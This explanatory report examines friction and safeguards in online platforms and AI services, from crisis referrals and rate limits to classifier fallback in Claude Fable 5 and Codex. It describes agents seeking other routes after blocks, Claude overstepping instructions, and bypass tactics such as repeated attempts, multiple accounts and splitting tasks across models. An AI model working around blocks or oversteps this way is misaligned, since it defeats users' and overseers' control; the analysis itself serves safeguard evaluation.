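Standard crisis text can make people feel dismissed. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed users and clinicians about refusals in mental health conversations. One user felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor, which he already knew he could do. A clinician warned that a reply containing only a crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". The Koko trial offers some support for this concern, as 53% of people who were unlikely to use the services said they just wanted to chat.

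Talking to a chatbot can also lead people to seek human help. Of the 53 people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed about using AI in a mental health crisis, 42 were satisfied. Some found repeated advice to call a helpline frustrating, while others went on to seek support from people they knew. About a third had turned to AI because they feared other people would judge them. If a chatbot stops responding to someone with that fear, they may lose the only conversation they were willing to have.

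But the survey can't show that the conversations made people safer. It included only people who had already chosen to use AI, and anyone who came to serious harm would have been unlikely to answer. Only four respondents said they had been actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot. The mental health experts the researchers interviewed considered human contact essential.

Nepal and colleagues tested what chatbots do when a user turns down a referral. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 models. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined outside help up to ten times, for as long as the model kept recommending it. Every model recommended outside help at first, in 99.7% of cases in its first reply. After that they differed enormously:

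| Model | Refusals after which it still recommended help (average, out of 10) | Replies after a refusal that asked about the user's safety | Replies after a refusal that offered to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.94 | 2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

Neither pattern is obviously right. A user may feel rejected by Gemini ten times in a row. Claude kept talking with the user and checking on them, but it almost never recommended anyone else again until the user changed the subject. Models that stopped making referrals sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support, which could encourage the emotional reliance that OpenAI counts as a problem. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one persisted less with referrals.

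Common Sense Media (2026) seems to contradict Nepal and colleagues. It tested Claude with accounts that represented teenagers and found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when users pushed back. But its testers used the consumer app, where Claude has a system prompt and the banner can appear, while Nepal and colleagues used the models through a developer interface without a system prompt. Nepal and colleagues also counted only recommendations of outside help, so a model that stopped recommending help but kept asking about the user's safety could count as giving up in their study and as holding firm in Common Sense Media's.

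Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what was stopping them, which is the approach the Koko trial had tested. Asking would keep the conversation open alongside the referral, and the model could use the answer to address the user's specific concern. Chatbots can also partly avoid the conflict between referral and conversation by showing a banner with a crisis line number beside the reply. Doing both is probably better than doing only one, though no trial has compared these options in a chatbot.

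### Break reminders and the new laws

ChatGPT reminds users to take a break during long sessions whether or not they show signs of distress, so the reminders reach many people who are fine. OpenAI has published no separate figures on whether the reminders shorten sessions or improve well-being. Like other repeated warnings, they may lose their effect as people get used to them. A badly timed reminder could also interrupt someone who has just started to describe a crisis.

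California now requires both kinds of message from companion chatbots, which can meet users' social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Since January 2026, its law SB 243 has required operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. As passed in 2025, the law also requires operators to publish their protocol for handling these cases. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. It requires operators to remind users of any age every three hours that they are not talking to a human, but it does not require reminders to take a break.

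These laws set a minimum for products that, according to the non-profit Partnership on AI (2026), respond to risk in different and often opaque ways. But Nepal and colleagues found that every model they tested already gave a referral when a user first disclosed suicidal thoughts, and that current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do if the user declines. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. An operator could increase that number by showing the message more often, even if nobody called.

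## Do friction and limits reduce misuse, or only use?

Daily caps, waiting periods and small fees discourage use by making each attempt take more time or money, rather than by persuasion, and the user decides whether to go on. Friction also burdens honest users, so it is worth having only if misusers run into it more often or give up more easily.

### Attempts, caps and accounts

Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 2% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 87% for 100 attempts and 10% for five, so a rate limit (a cap on requests in a given time) looks very effective. With a weaker safeguard, the same cap does much less for someone who needs only one success:

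| Chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 87% | 2 |
| 2% | 5 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 100 | Almost 100% | 50 |
| 50% | 5 | 97% | 2.5 |

The cap removes 95% of the successes in both cases, so a spammer who needs thousands of messages loses nearly all of them. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer needs only one attempt to work, and against the weak safeguard the cap lowers the chance that at least one does by about three percentage points.

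Real attempts aren't independent. The 2% may be an average over very different people. If one misuser in ten has a method that works 20% of the time and the other nine have nothing that works, about 10% of misusers succeed within 100 attempts, and a cap of five lowers this to 6.7%. The cap then stops a third of the people who would have succeeded, compared with almost nine in ten if every attempt had an independent 2% chance. Misusers can also learn from failure. If the chance starts at 2% and rises by two points after each failed attempt, a misuser succeeds within five attempts 27% of the time.

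A cap usually applies to an account, and one person may have several. Twenty accounts with five attempts each restore the full 100 attempts and the 87% chance, as does one account over 20 days if the cap resets daily. How well a cap works therefore depends on how expensive new accounts are, how well the provider can link them, and whether anyone looks at the account before the 20 days are up.

Charging for each attempt works similarly. If 2% of attempts succeed, a misuser needs 50 attempts on average, so a charge of $1 per attempt makes one success cost about $50. That would make spamming unprofitable for someone who earns a cent per message, but it wouldn't deter a thief who expects to steal thousands of dollars.

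A cap on requests can easily pass the cost model's test (r + f below 1) if misuse needs far more requests than honest work. A delay for everyone passes only if misusers are less patient than honest users, which is plausible for people acting on impulse but not for people carrying out a plan.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp users can forward a message to several chats at once, so a rumour can multiply at every step. If everyone who receives it forwards it to 20 chats, it reaches 8,000 chats in three steps. With a limit of five, it reaches 125.

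WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* announced a test of the five-chat limit in India, where people forward more messages than in any other country. Nieman Lab reported that the company extended the limit to users worldwide in January 2019, after six months of testing. In April 2020, WhatsApp limited forwarding to one chat at a time for messages that people had already forwarded many times.

WhatsApp says its earlier limits reduced total forwarding by 25% worldwide. Later in April 2020, according to 9to5Google's *WhatsApp limits message forwarding to prevent spread of COVID-19 misinformation* (2020), the company reported that the spread of highly forwarded messages had dropped by almost 70%.

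Both figures measure how much people forwarded messages. WhatsApp can't count how many of those messages were false, because end-to-end encryption prevents it from reading them. The 70% drop also follows partly from the limit itself. If everyone had been forwarding these messages to five chats, a limit of one would have cut the count by 80% without changing anyone's intentions. Forwarding had also just surged at the start of the pandemic, and some of that increase would probably have faded anyway. NDTV pointed out that people could still copy the text into other chats by hand, which presumably wouldn't count as forwarding.

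WhatsApp's forwarding limits slowed honest users' messages in the same way as rumours. The company acknowledged that people forward useful information, jokes and prayers, and had been using the app to organise public support for health workers.

In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues estimated the effect independently, using a model from epidemiology. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and built a network linking groups that shared a member. In the simulation, each person who saw a false message had some chance of forwarding it, to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups depending on the limit tested.

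WhatsApp's forwarding limits slowed the spread of content by about a factor of ten. Cutting the limit from the original 256 forwards to five slowed it by up to a factor of 100. But the limits didn't stop highly viral content from reaching the whole network. A group could hold 256 people, so even five forwards could reach more than a thousand.

A delay can still help if interest in a rumour fades before the rumour spreads widely. About 80% of the images the researchers tracked lasted no more than two days, though in India two days could be enough for a message to take hold among half of the users in these groups. The researchers suggest using the delay to identify a false message and switch off forwarding for it. An AI provider could similarly use a rate limit to give reviewers time to examine an account before its user makes many more attempts.

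The simulation covers only public groups, while most WhatsApp conversations are private. It also assumes that people don't adapt to the limit, and it predates the one-chat rule.

### Twitter's prompts to read or comment

In 2020 Twitter tried a prompt that appeared when people were about to retweet an article they hadn't opened. According to Twitter's figures, reproduced in TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* (2020), people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and 33% more of them opened an article before retweeting it. Some then decided not to share. This friction benefits honest users, who end up better informed, but the figures don't show whether false stories spread less.

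The other prompt, which Twitter introduced on 20 October 2020 before the US presidential election, encouraged people to add their own comment. Twitter (2020) reported that plain retweets fell by 23%, retweets with a comment rose by 26%, and sharing overall fell by 20%. Many of the additional comments showed little thought; 45% were a single word. Twitter withdrew the prompt in December.

The company said that the change had slowed misleading information by reducing sharing as a whole. Honest sharing must therefore have fallen too. *Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) measured the effect using more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets. Morales explains in Nieman Lab's *Can ❤️s change minds?* (2023) that retweets of these outlets fell by over 15% on average. The drop was no larger, and if anything slightly smaller, for outlets where misinformation is common. Visits to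 news websites also fell.

In the cost model, that is r = 0.85 and f = 0.15, which add up to 1. Twitter could have achieved about the same result by discarding 15% of retweets at random. Retweets fell by more than 20% for left-wing outlets but by only 5% for right-wing ones, so the burden wasn't politically neutral either. The election may have affected the size of the overall fall, but it seems less likely to have hidden a much larger effect on unreliable outlets.

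A randomised experiment gives friction a better result. During the 2022 US midterm campaign, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, showed 3,501 American Twitter users two false and two true political tweets and asked whether they wanted to share one. With no intervention, 28% shared a false tweet and 30% shared a true one. The other groups met one of four obstacles first:

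| Before sharing | Change in sharing of false tweets | Change in sharing of true tweets |
|---|---|---|
| One extra click | −3.6 points | No effect |
| Reminder that false news is circulating | −11.5 points | +8.1 points |
| Offer of a fact-check | −13.6 points | −7.8 points |
| Request to rate the tweets' accuracy and political leaning | −14.1 points | No effect |

The extra click reduced sharing of false tweets by about an eighth and did not change sharing of true ones. This differs from what Ershov and Morales found, perhaps because they compared outlets instead of individual stories, and unreliable outlets also publish true stories. People may also be more careful in a survey than when scrolling a feed, although participants who chose to share a tweet then went to Twitter to confirm it. Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022), in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, had earlier found that each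 additional click substantially reduced sharing on Facebook in France, but they studied only false statements, so their experiment can't show how extra clicks affect the sharing of true ones.

The reminder had about three times the effect of the click alone. The Australian experiments on warnings couldn't separate the effect of the message from that of the pause, but this comparison suggests that most of the effect can come from the message. Guriev and colleagues estimate that the interventions worked mainly by making people think about their reputation and by making sharing more of a nuisance, and hardly at all by changing beliefs about which tweets were true. The reputation effect may not carry over to AI assistants, because a private chat has no audience.

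### Reddit's quarantines

Reddit has used stronger friction on whole communities. When it quarantines one, members can still post, but visitors see a warning page and have to choose to continue, and the community disappears from search results, recommendations and the page of popular posts.

Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, known for misogyny, in September 2018 and r/The_Donald, known for racist and far-right posts, in June 2019. In *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) analysed the six months before and after each quarantine. They used more than 85 million posts and compared each community with 100 others that Reddit hadn't quarantined, to account for site-wide changes.

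| After the quarantine | r/TheRedPill | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| New users | Down 79.5% | Down 58% |
| Posting by existing members | Down 52.4% | Up 3.8% (not significant) |
| Misogynistic or racist language | Little change | Little change |

The quarantine sharply cut recruitment, although the researchers had considered that it might make a community more attractive, as forbidden things sometimes are. Newcomers typically arrive by chance or out of curiosity, and the quarantine removed most of the ways they could stumble on these communities, whereas existing members already knew how to find them.

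The language result measures how members wrote and doesn't account for how much. If r/TheRedPill's members posted half as much in the same tone, the community produced much less misogyny in total. Some of it may have moved elsewhere, though. Chandrasekharan and colleagues looked only inside the two communities, and they cite earlier research in which members of r/CoonTown, a racist community that Reddit had banned, more than doubled their posting on r/The_Donald. *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022), a second study of the r/The_Donald quarantine, warns that an intervention can have good effects locally and bad ones across the platform.

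The new-user figures and the language measures do not separate honest use from misuse. Someone who wanted to discuss the president's policies on r/The_Donald faced the same warning page and lost the same potential audience as someone who posted racist abuse. Reddit accepted this drawback to avoid banning the subreddit, but banned it a year later.

The quarantines suggest that AI services could reduce the number of people who start misusing a harmful feature by making it harder to find. They give little reason to expect that this would reduce misuse by people who have already started.

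### Usage limits and charges for blocked requests

AI companies have published much less about what their friction achieves. Google temporarily limits usage of the Gemini API when it suspects misuse, but it doesn't publish how low the limits are or what users do after being limited. It promises an appeal link with a suspension or closure, but not with a usage limit, so an honest developer whose application slows down may find it harder to get the limit lifted.

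Such limits are suited to curbing spam, mass-produced images and automated testing of a safeguard for weak points, because these all depend on volume. They offer little protection against a user who needs only one good answer.

Anthropic has tried charging for some blocked requests. In June 2026, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a request would be free if a classifier blocked it before the model produced any output, so anyone looking for a way past the classifiers paid nothing for those failed attempts. By September, Anthropic had introduced a charge as a measure against coordinated attacks. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, it applies to requests blocked for biology, frontier language model development, or distillation, which here means attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

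The average cost of one success is the charge divided by the chance of success. If a blocked request costs one cent and 2% of attempts get through, a success costs 50 cents, which deters nobody. If one in a million gets through, it costs $10,000. The charge therefore adds the most deterrence where the classifier is already very good. It should also work relatively well against distillation, because a rival training its own model on the extracted reasoning needs many successful requests. Someone who needs a single biology answer can afford many failures, unless Anthropic notices them first.

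Honest users whose requests the classifier flags by mistake also pay. Anthropic says it charges only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest, and blocked cybersecurity requests remain free. This is a sensible way to limit the burden on honest users, but if misuse is as rare as in the earlier examples, they are probably still most of the people who pay. Each charge is only a cent, so the refusal itself is likely to bother them more. Anthropic has not published figures on whether coordinated attacks became less frequent after the change.

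### Grok's image restriction

In January 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began requiring payment for its image tool while people were misusing it on a huge scale. On 29 December 2025, the social network X had given users a feature for altering real photographs with its chatbot, Grok, including by removing people's clothes. Interest surged two days later, after Musk posted an image of himself in a bikini.

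An article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) puts Grok's output at more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. That is a fourteenfold increase. Two groups estimated how many were sexualised:

| Source of the estimate | Period | Sexualised images |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Nine days | At least 1.8 million of women |
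| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | About 3 million of adults and children |

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center, a campaign group, used AI to help analyse a sample of 20,000 images, classed 65% as sexualised and applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the Center's estimate for images of children at 23,000.

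Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the tool had been free with daily limits, so it already had some friction. A per-person limit does little to reduce the total when many people each make a few images. At ten images a day, for example, fewer than 50,000 users could have produced all of the sexualized images. Such a limit also still allows serious harm, because one image is enough to humiliate the person in it.

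On 9 January, Grok began telling users on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. No comparable count seems to exist for the following days. The closest evidence is a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026), which describes "a noticeable decline" in explicit deepfakes compared with days earlier but gives no number. A decline is to be expected when most users lose access. The report also doesn't show how many users moved to Grok's separate app and website, where, as Holyrood noted, people could still generate images without paying.

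The restriction's effect can also be measured by itself for only five days, because X added technical restrictions on 14 January, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Any fall after that date may be due more to limits on what the tool would produce than to the price. Lower output also did not remove images already in circulation. The Center found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

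Officials objected to the principle of the restriction. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said, "Paid subscription or non-paid subscription, we don't want to see such images" (Star Tribune, *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes*). A day earlier, the Commission had ordered X to keep all data relating to its AI (Agence Europe, *X's restricting Grok AI to paying users "doesn't change" fundamental issue*). Downing Street called the move insulting to victims and said it turned creating unlawful images into "a premium service". Ofcom, the British regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its global revenue for breaching the Online Safety Act.

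Requiring payment can deter some misuse, because subscribers have given X their names and payment details and so have more reason to fear being identified. But the subscription cost $8 a month however many images a subscriber made, so committed misusers could continue for a few cents an image. Meanwhile, people who had used the free tool on X for harmless pictures lost it altogether. Blocking the output is the better safeguard for images that are unlawful whoever makes them, because it stops misusers who pay and lets everyone else keep the tool.

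### Approval prompts in AI agents

AI agents add another kind of friction when they ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. These prompts are meant to help the user catch an agent that misunderstands its task, oversteps it, or follows malicious instructions hidden in something it has read. They can't stop a user who wants to cause harm.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic reports an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People could be reading the prompts and still approve most of them, because most of the commands are probably safe. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly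 dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits the habituation that browser researchers found with security warnings, but it may also have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

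People also seem to approve finished work more readily with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that the approval rate for code from GitHub's Copilot rose by 9.1 percentage points as people reviewed more of it. Among reviewers who had dealt with several AI agents, the rate rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin, which suggests that the rise came more from a change in the reviewers than from an improvement in any one agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

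Too many prompts can also lead people to turn the safeguard off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 80 of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, so even an attentive user could have approved it. But turning off prompts isn't always careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved their attention from single commands to the work as a whole.

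Developers of agents have responded by asking users for approval less often. One method lets the agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that this cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Another method, Anthropic's auto mode, uses a classifier to review risky actions in the user's place. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions.

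Anthropic was arguing for its own new default, and comparing the classifier with bored testers makes it look better than it should. Anthropic's data from real use also favor auto mode, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

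Repeated attempts matter for agents too, since a blocked agent often looks for another route. If auto mode missed 11% of dangerous actions and each try were independent, at least one of three tries would get through about 30% of the time. Anthropic instructs Claude not to work around a block, and after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. People may read these prompts because they are rare. Users already look harder at some requests than others, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and 3% of the individual commands.

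## What happens when a risky request goes to a weaker model?

When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic usually passes it to a weaker Claude model. The user still gets an immediate answer, though it may be worse. This fallback prevents harm only where the stronger model could do something dangerous that the weaker one can't, because a misuser loses nothing if the weaker model can do the task.

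### How a Claude conversation changes models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable's cybersecurity check. A probe that reads the model's internal activations screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system combines the two results to determine whether to stop the reply.

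Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of cyber misuse and on attacks generated by its own automated testers. It weighted this data towards long tasks in which Claude works as an agent, because it considers these the route to widespread abuse.

In the Claude apps, an Opus model then re-runs the stopped request in the same conversation, with a notice and a label naming the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. After the user switches back, the same check may trigger again because the original request is still in the conversation. One flagged message can therefore lead to weaker answers to many harmless ones. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API have to set up a fallback themselves. Without one, the request fails and returns a category that indicates the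 reason.

The model that takes over depends on the topic and has changed over time:

| Model the user chose | Flagged biology request | Flagged cyber request | Suspected distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 in September | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5 | No fallback | Opus 4.8 | Blocked outright |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Blocked outright |

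Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* doesn't explain why the Opus models block distillation outright. A likely reason is that a fallback would still help a rival trying to copy Claude's reasoning, since the rival could also learn from a weaker model's reasoning. Fable and Opus 5.5 also switch to a weaker model for a narrow set of requests about developing frontier AI models.

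Opus has its own safeguards and may refuse the request too. All recent frontier Claude models also have an older set of classifiers that block a narrow range of requests about chemical and biological weapons.

### Why let any model answer?

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic called an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable". Its safety argument is based on uplift, meaning help towards serious harm that a person couldn't get from other sources. Opus 4.8 was already on general release, so falling back to it gives no new help to someone seeking to cause harm. Refusing on Fable alone would add no protection, because the user could choose Opus from the same menu.

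To withhold more, Anthropic would have to refuse the topic on all its models. How fallback compares with that depends on how much weaker Opus 4.8 is at harmful tasks. The system card gives results for both models, using Mythos 5 to show what Fable could do without its cyber safeguards:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus as a share of Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits from known Firefox crashes | 88.4% of trials | 8.8% | 10% |
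| Progress towards exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine (out of 16 steps) | 10.75 | 5.56 | 52% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% of tasks | 78.1% | 93% |

If harm is proportional to success on these tests, switching to Opus removes 90% of the harm from Firefox exploits (r = 0.10 in the cost model) but only 7% of the harm from reproducing known flaws. The switch would therefore barely hinder someone misusing the model to reproduce known flaws.

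An honest user with the same task loses just as much as a misuser. A security tester who needs Firefox exploits gets only a tenth of what Fable could have provided, so f is 0.90. Whenever misusers and honest users want the same thing, r and f add up to 1, however large the capability gap between the two models. Fallback is then no better than the better of allowing and blocking.

Fallback has an advantage when the legitimate users it affects need help with easier tasks than misusers do. Opus can explain a lab result or fix an ordinary bug nearly as well as Fable, but someone building an exploit may need the stronger model.

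An independent test by Vals AI suggests that this difference can be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions with fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. With refusals counted as failures instead, the score fell to 55.56%, so Opus must have correctly answered more than a third of all the questions after Fable's safeguards stopped them. Even if Fable without its safeguards would have scored 100%, fallback lost only about 15% as many points as blocking would have.

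With f at 0.15 and r at 0.10, fallback would easily pass the r + f test, although the two figures come from different subjects. Exam questions also suit a weaker model. A scientist designing a new drug over several weeks would probably lose much more from fallback, and Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for that work. These scientists need verified access more than a better fallback.

The comparison between models also leaves out any work Fable does before the switch. When Anthropic ran Fable's safeguards on the Chrome test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. If the switch happens then, Opus takes over a conversation that already contains some of Fable's work. This head start may be small, since Anthropic reports that Fable made no progress on its cyber tests when a flag ended the task instead of switching models. However, nobody was trying to get round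 the classifiers in those tests.

A patient misuser could also use both models, asking Fable for the parts of a project that look harmless and Opus for the rest. They might achieve more this way than with Opus alone, and the published scores don't cover this case.

### Four categories of cyber request

After Fable's return in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish. In this table, "block" means that Fable doesn't answer. In the apps, the request usually goes to Opus instead.

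| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
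| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits requests that would help attackers far more than defenders. Some of the prohibited techniques have legitimate uses, and Anthropic acknowledges that defenders use a few of them regularly, but it blocks them because they can do so much damage and often appear in real attacks.

The mail-server request from earlier falls into several categories at once. Patching a known flaw is benign, while writing a program to exploit it is high-risk. Finding the flaw could be low-risk or high-risk, depending on whether other available models could also find it. A classifier can't easily judge this in advance, because it may not be clear how hard a flaw is to find until a model has found it.

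The safety margin lies mostly in the low-risk category and extends into the benign one. A wide margin catches more harmful requests and also limits what a bypass can achieve. Many bypasses shift a classifier's boundary only slightly or unlock one behaviour. If the boundary is set well within the range of harmless requests, a small shift lets through requests that were probably harmless. A wide margin gives much less protection against a universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous requests.

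### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that recalling models over such findings would halt almost all frontier model releases, because no model can resist every bypass, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

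The order followed the Amazon researchers' report. According to Anthropic, the researchers' bypass reached only into the safety margin and involved routine defensive work. The company then worked with the government on the classifier that now stops the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

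The 99% figure is less impressive because Fable now passes the stopped requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could reproduce the Amazon results. Unless Opus's own safeguards intervene, the user still gets the help. The new classifier may have been more useful if someone could have developed the technique into something more dangerous. It probably also helped persuade the government to let Fable return.

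### Fewer fallbacks in biology

Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology blocked because it no longer thought its narrow weapons classifiers were enough. It was worried about well-resourced groups, and the model had become much better at real laboratory problems. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Models of Fable's class did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a classifier built to catch obvious weapons questions would miss that use.

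A better classifier would have taken weeks or months longer. Launching with a crude one let Anthropic give programmers and other users the full model sooner, while people with biology questions got Opus.

Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August, so Fable itself now answers more questions about symptoms and school biology and helps more with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback.

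The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products, but its effect on the total number of fallbacks depends on how people use each product. If biology caused 70% of fallbacks in the chat apps and 10% in Claude Code, for example, the total would fall by about 60% in the apps and 9% in Claude Code.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could also see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. When honest customers leave, a provider may log fewer false positives even if its classifier hasn't improved.

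A classifier can produce fewer fallbacks by getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones or just by becoming more lenient. To tell which happened, we would need to know how much misuse it missed before and after the change. Anthropic's announcement of the August update gave no miss rate for either version.

### Rerouting in Codex

Four months before Fable's launch, OpenAI had tried a similar approach in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model was that capable. OpenAI used a two-tier check like the one on Astra to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2.

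At first, OpenAI didn't always tell users when it rerouted their requests to a weaker model. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post, a paying Codex user reported on 12 February that the service had suddenly become slower and felt different. The logs showed that GPT-5.2 was answering. The user later wrote that the problem had come back despite identity verification. OpenAI planned to add notices about rerouting, according to a statement that a user quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

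In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan describes how repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests until the restriction lapsed or the user obtained verified access. This affects far more honest work than switching models within one Claude conversation. Vaughan collected complaints from developers who had been working on login code, network protocols, a machine-learning competition or, in one case, tidying up a user interface. The complaints show that honest users were affected, but not how often, because people who had no trouble had little reason to post. OpenAI acknowledged that while it was adjusting its monitors, they might affect developers and security professionals.

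OpenAI's tests suggest that such mistakes were common in difficult cases. On borderline examples and past misses, the reasoning model in the second tier caught 88.8% of the risky replies, but only 24.1% of the replies it flagged were risky. The 24.1% figure could be higher on ordinary traffic because most cases are easier, or lower because misuse is rarer.

It isn't clear that GPT-5.2 was much weaker at the tasks OpenAI wanted to restrict. Irregular, a security company, tested both models on separate hacking skills, while OpenAI's Cyber Range tested complete attacks on simulated networks:

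| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks (Irregular) | 86% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | 72% | 80% |
| Avoiding detection (Irregular) | 53% | 53% |
| Complete attacks (Cyber Range) | 80% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on all of Irregular's tests, though Irregular ran the two models in different software. The Cyber Range result is more relevant to OpenAI's concern about sustained attack campaigns. But GPT-5.2's 47% score there comes from counting four scenarios with no GPT-5.2 result as failures. On the other 11, GPT-5.2 solved seven and GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten. Rerouting may have hindered someone running a long operation, but it would have withheld little from someone who needed help with a single step.

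By June, OpenAI had changed its approach for GPT-5.6. It told Codex users that a risky request might take longer while an extra check ran, and that they could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model. It promised that this control wouldn't switch models silently. A later version of the help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions the retry and says only that the answer may continue after the check or may not appear. For API requests, OpenAI may instead return an error and temporarily suspend access. In these products, OpenAI now seems to prefer a delay and a possible block to an automatic switch.

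### What the published figures measure

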